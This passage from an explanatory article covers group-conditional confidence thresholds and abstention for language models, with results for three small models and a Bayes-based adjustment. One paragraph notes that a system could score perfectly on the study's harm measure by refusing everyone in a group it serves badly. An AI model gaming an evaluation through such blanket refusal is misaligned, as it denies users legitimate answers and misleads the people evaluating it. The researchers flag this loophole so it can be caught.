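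Clustering is another way to borrow data from other groups. It gives groups with similar scores a shared threshold. The survey study cites 2023 work by Ding and colleagues in which clustered thresholds restored coverage for classes with too few cases to calibrate on their own. If the groups in a cluster have the same distribution of scores, coverage is guaranteed for each group, which isn't the case when a group's threshold is mixed with the population's. Otherwise, coverage is guaranteed only on average across the cluster.

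Clustering works best when there are many groups with a moderate amount of data each. Fifteen scores are hardly enough to tell which cluster a group belongs to, and the life insurer had the same problem with small sectors. For groups this small, mixing has the advantage that it doesn't depend entirely on one cluster assignment.

### Falling back on a larger group

Selective methods can use a hierarchy instead of a weighted average. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* arranges questions in a tree, such as all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within a subject. For each group, it looks for the lowest confidence threshold that lets it certify an error rate of at most 10% among the answered questions. The model answers a question if its confidence passes the threshold for the question's most specific group. Otherwise,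 the method tries each larger group in turn, and the model abstains if its confidence passes none of their thresholds.

The method drops any group with fewer than 30 calibration cases and handles its questions in the larger group above it. In credibility terms, $Z$ is 0 with 29 cases and can be 1 with 30. In the running example, where $k$ is 45, Bühlmann's weight at 30 cases would be 0.4. In practice, $Z$ often stays at 0 beyond 30 cases, because the method divides its permitted 5% chance of a false certificate among all groups. With five groups in the tree, a group needs 44 answers without a mistake.

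A small group therefore loses its own guarantee. The larger group's certificate covers, only as a whole, the questions not already answered at the level of a smaller group. If 20 of 500 such questions come from speakers of a rare dialect, the model could get all 20 wrong without pushing the larger group's error rate above 10%.

The paper tested three small language models on 1,172 science questions. It repeated the test with 500 random splits, each using half of the questions for calibration.

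| Model | Error rate without abstention | One threshold: selective error, answer rate | Hierarchy: selective error, answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 7.0%, 85% | 1.8%, 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 6.7%, 70% | 2.0%, 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.3% | 5.4%, 29% | 2.5%, 8% |

With one threshold, the overall error rate exceeded 10% in 9–11% of trials. With the hierarchy, it exceeded 10% in 3% of trials for Gemma and in none for Qwen or Llama.

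Most of this improvement came from answering fewer questions. The researchers also set a single threshold so that each model answered exactly as many questions as it did with the hierarchy, and counted how often the worst group's error rate exceeded 10%. This happened 1.0% of the time for Qwen with either method, 2.0% for Llama with the single threshold and 2.2% with the hierarchy, and 2.4% for Gemma with either. The hierarchy did clearly better only for Gemma on a harder mix of questions. It has the practical advantage of finding a safe answer rate by itself, whereas the researchers needed that rate in advance to set the matched threshold.

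Separate thresholds helped more when the mix of questions changed after calibration. When hard questions rose from a third to half of the total, Qwen's error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials with one threshold and in none with separate thresholds. This result is partly circular because the groups were bands of Qwen's own confidence. When another model's confidence defined the bands, the limit was exceeded in 31% of trials with one threshold and 2% with separate thresholds.

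None of these groups were groups of people, and the tree was very shallow. A harder benchmark with 57 subjects and three difficulty levels would have 171 of the smallest groups, most of them too small to keep. Two of the models abstained on every question in that benchmark.

The guarantee limits errors but not refusals, which is why groups with more errors get fewer answers. The researchers measure harm by how far the worst group's error rate exceeds 10%, leaving out any group that gets no answers. A system could therefore score perfectly by refusing everyone in a group it serves badly, and the researchers advise developers to monitor answer rates as well.

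### A gradual version for selective prediction

A developer could avoid the abrupt switch at 30 cases by using the blended error rate to adjust the model's confidence. Suppose confidence is accurate for the population as a whole, where the error rate is 8%, and separates right from wrong answers equally well in every group. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer is wrong in group $g$ are then

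$$\text{odds}_g = \text{odds}_{\text{population}} \times \frac{r_g/(1-r_g)}{0.08/0.92},$$

where $r_g$ is the group's blended error rate.

Suppose a model is 95% confident in an answer and Chow's rule uses a 90% threshold. For a group with 3 errors in 15 answers, $r_g$ is 11% and confidence falls to 93%, so the model still answers. For a group with 81 errors in 405 answers, $r_g$ is 18.8% and confidence falls to 88%, so the case goes to a person. Both groups have a 20% error rate, but the adjustment is larger for the second because there is more evidence. A group with no record keeps the original 95%. Members of the same group can get different decisions if the model's original confidence in their answers differs.

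This calculation has no conformal guarantee, and its assumption about confidence can fail, as Grimbly's results for African languages show. The adjustment would then correct average confidence but still let many confident errors through.

### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to compare all three approaches as warnings for individual users. The survey study compares mixed thresholds with two conformal methods but does not include abstention. Zhang and Tuoto compare conformal intervals with shrinkage, but only as estimates for whole areas. The hierarchical method abstains and borrows from larger groups, but the paper on it does not compare it with a gradual weight.

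A rough calculation shows what such a comparison might find. In the running example, warning every group with at least three errors in 15 audited answers covers 13.7% of all answers. Suppose a selective method puts warnings on about the same number of answers, those with the lowest confidence. The table gives the share of all wrong answers that would carry a warning under each method, assuming that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with equal spread. The two AUROC values are those Grimbly found for English and for African languages.

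| Basis of the warning | Wrong answers that carry a warning |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 14% |
| The group's audit record | 20% |
| Confidence, AUROC of 0.60 | 22% |
| Confidence, AUROC of 0.82 | 51% |

An informative confidence score catches far more wrong answers than the group's record does. If the score is nearly useless, the two catch about the same number, and the group's record may add information that the score lacks. The group's record would catch more if the standard deviation between groups were larger than the 4 percentage points assumed here.

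A real test would need labelled answers from many users, including enough from rare groups to measure their true error rates. It would also have to give every method the same number of labels for calibration and let each one issue the same number of warnings. Otherwise the most cautious method would look the most accurate, as the hierarchy did until its researchers matched the answer rates.
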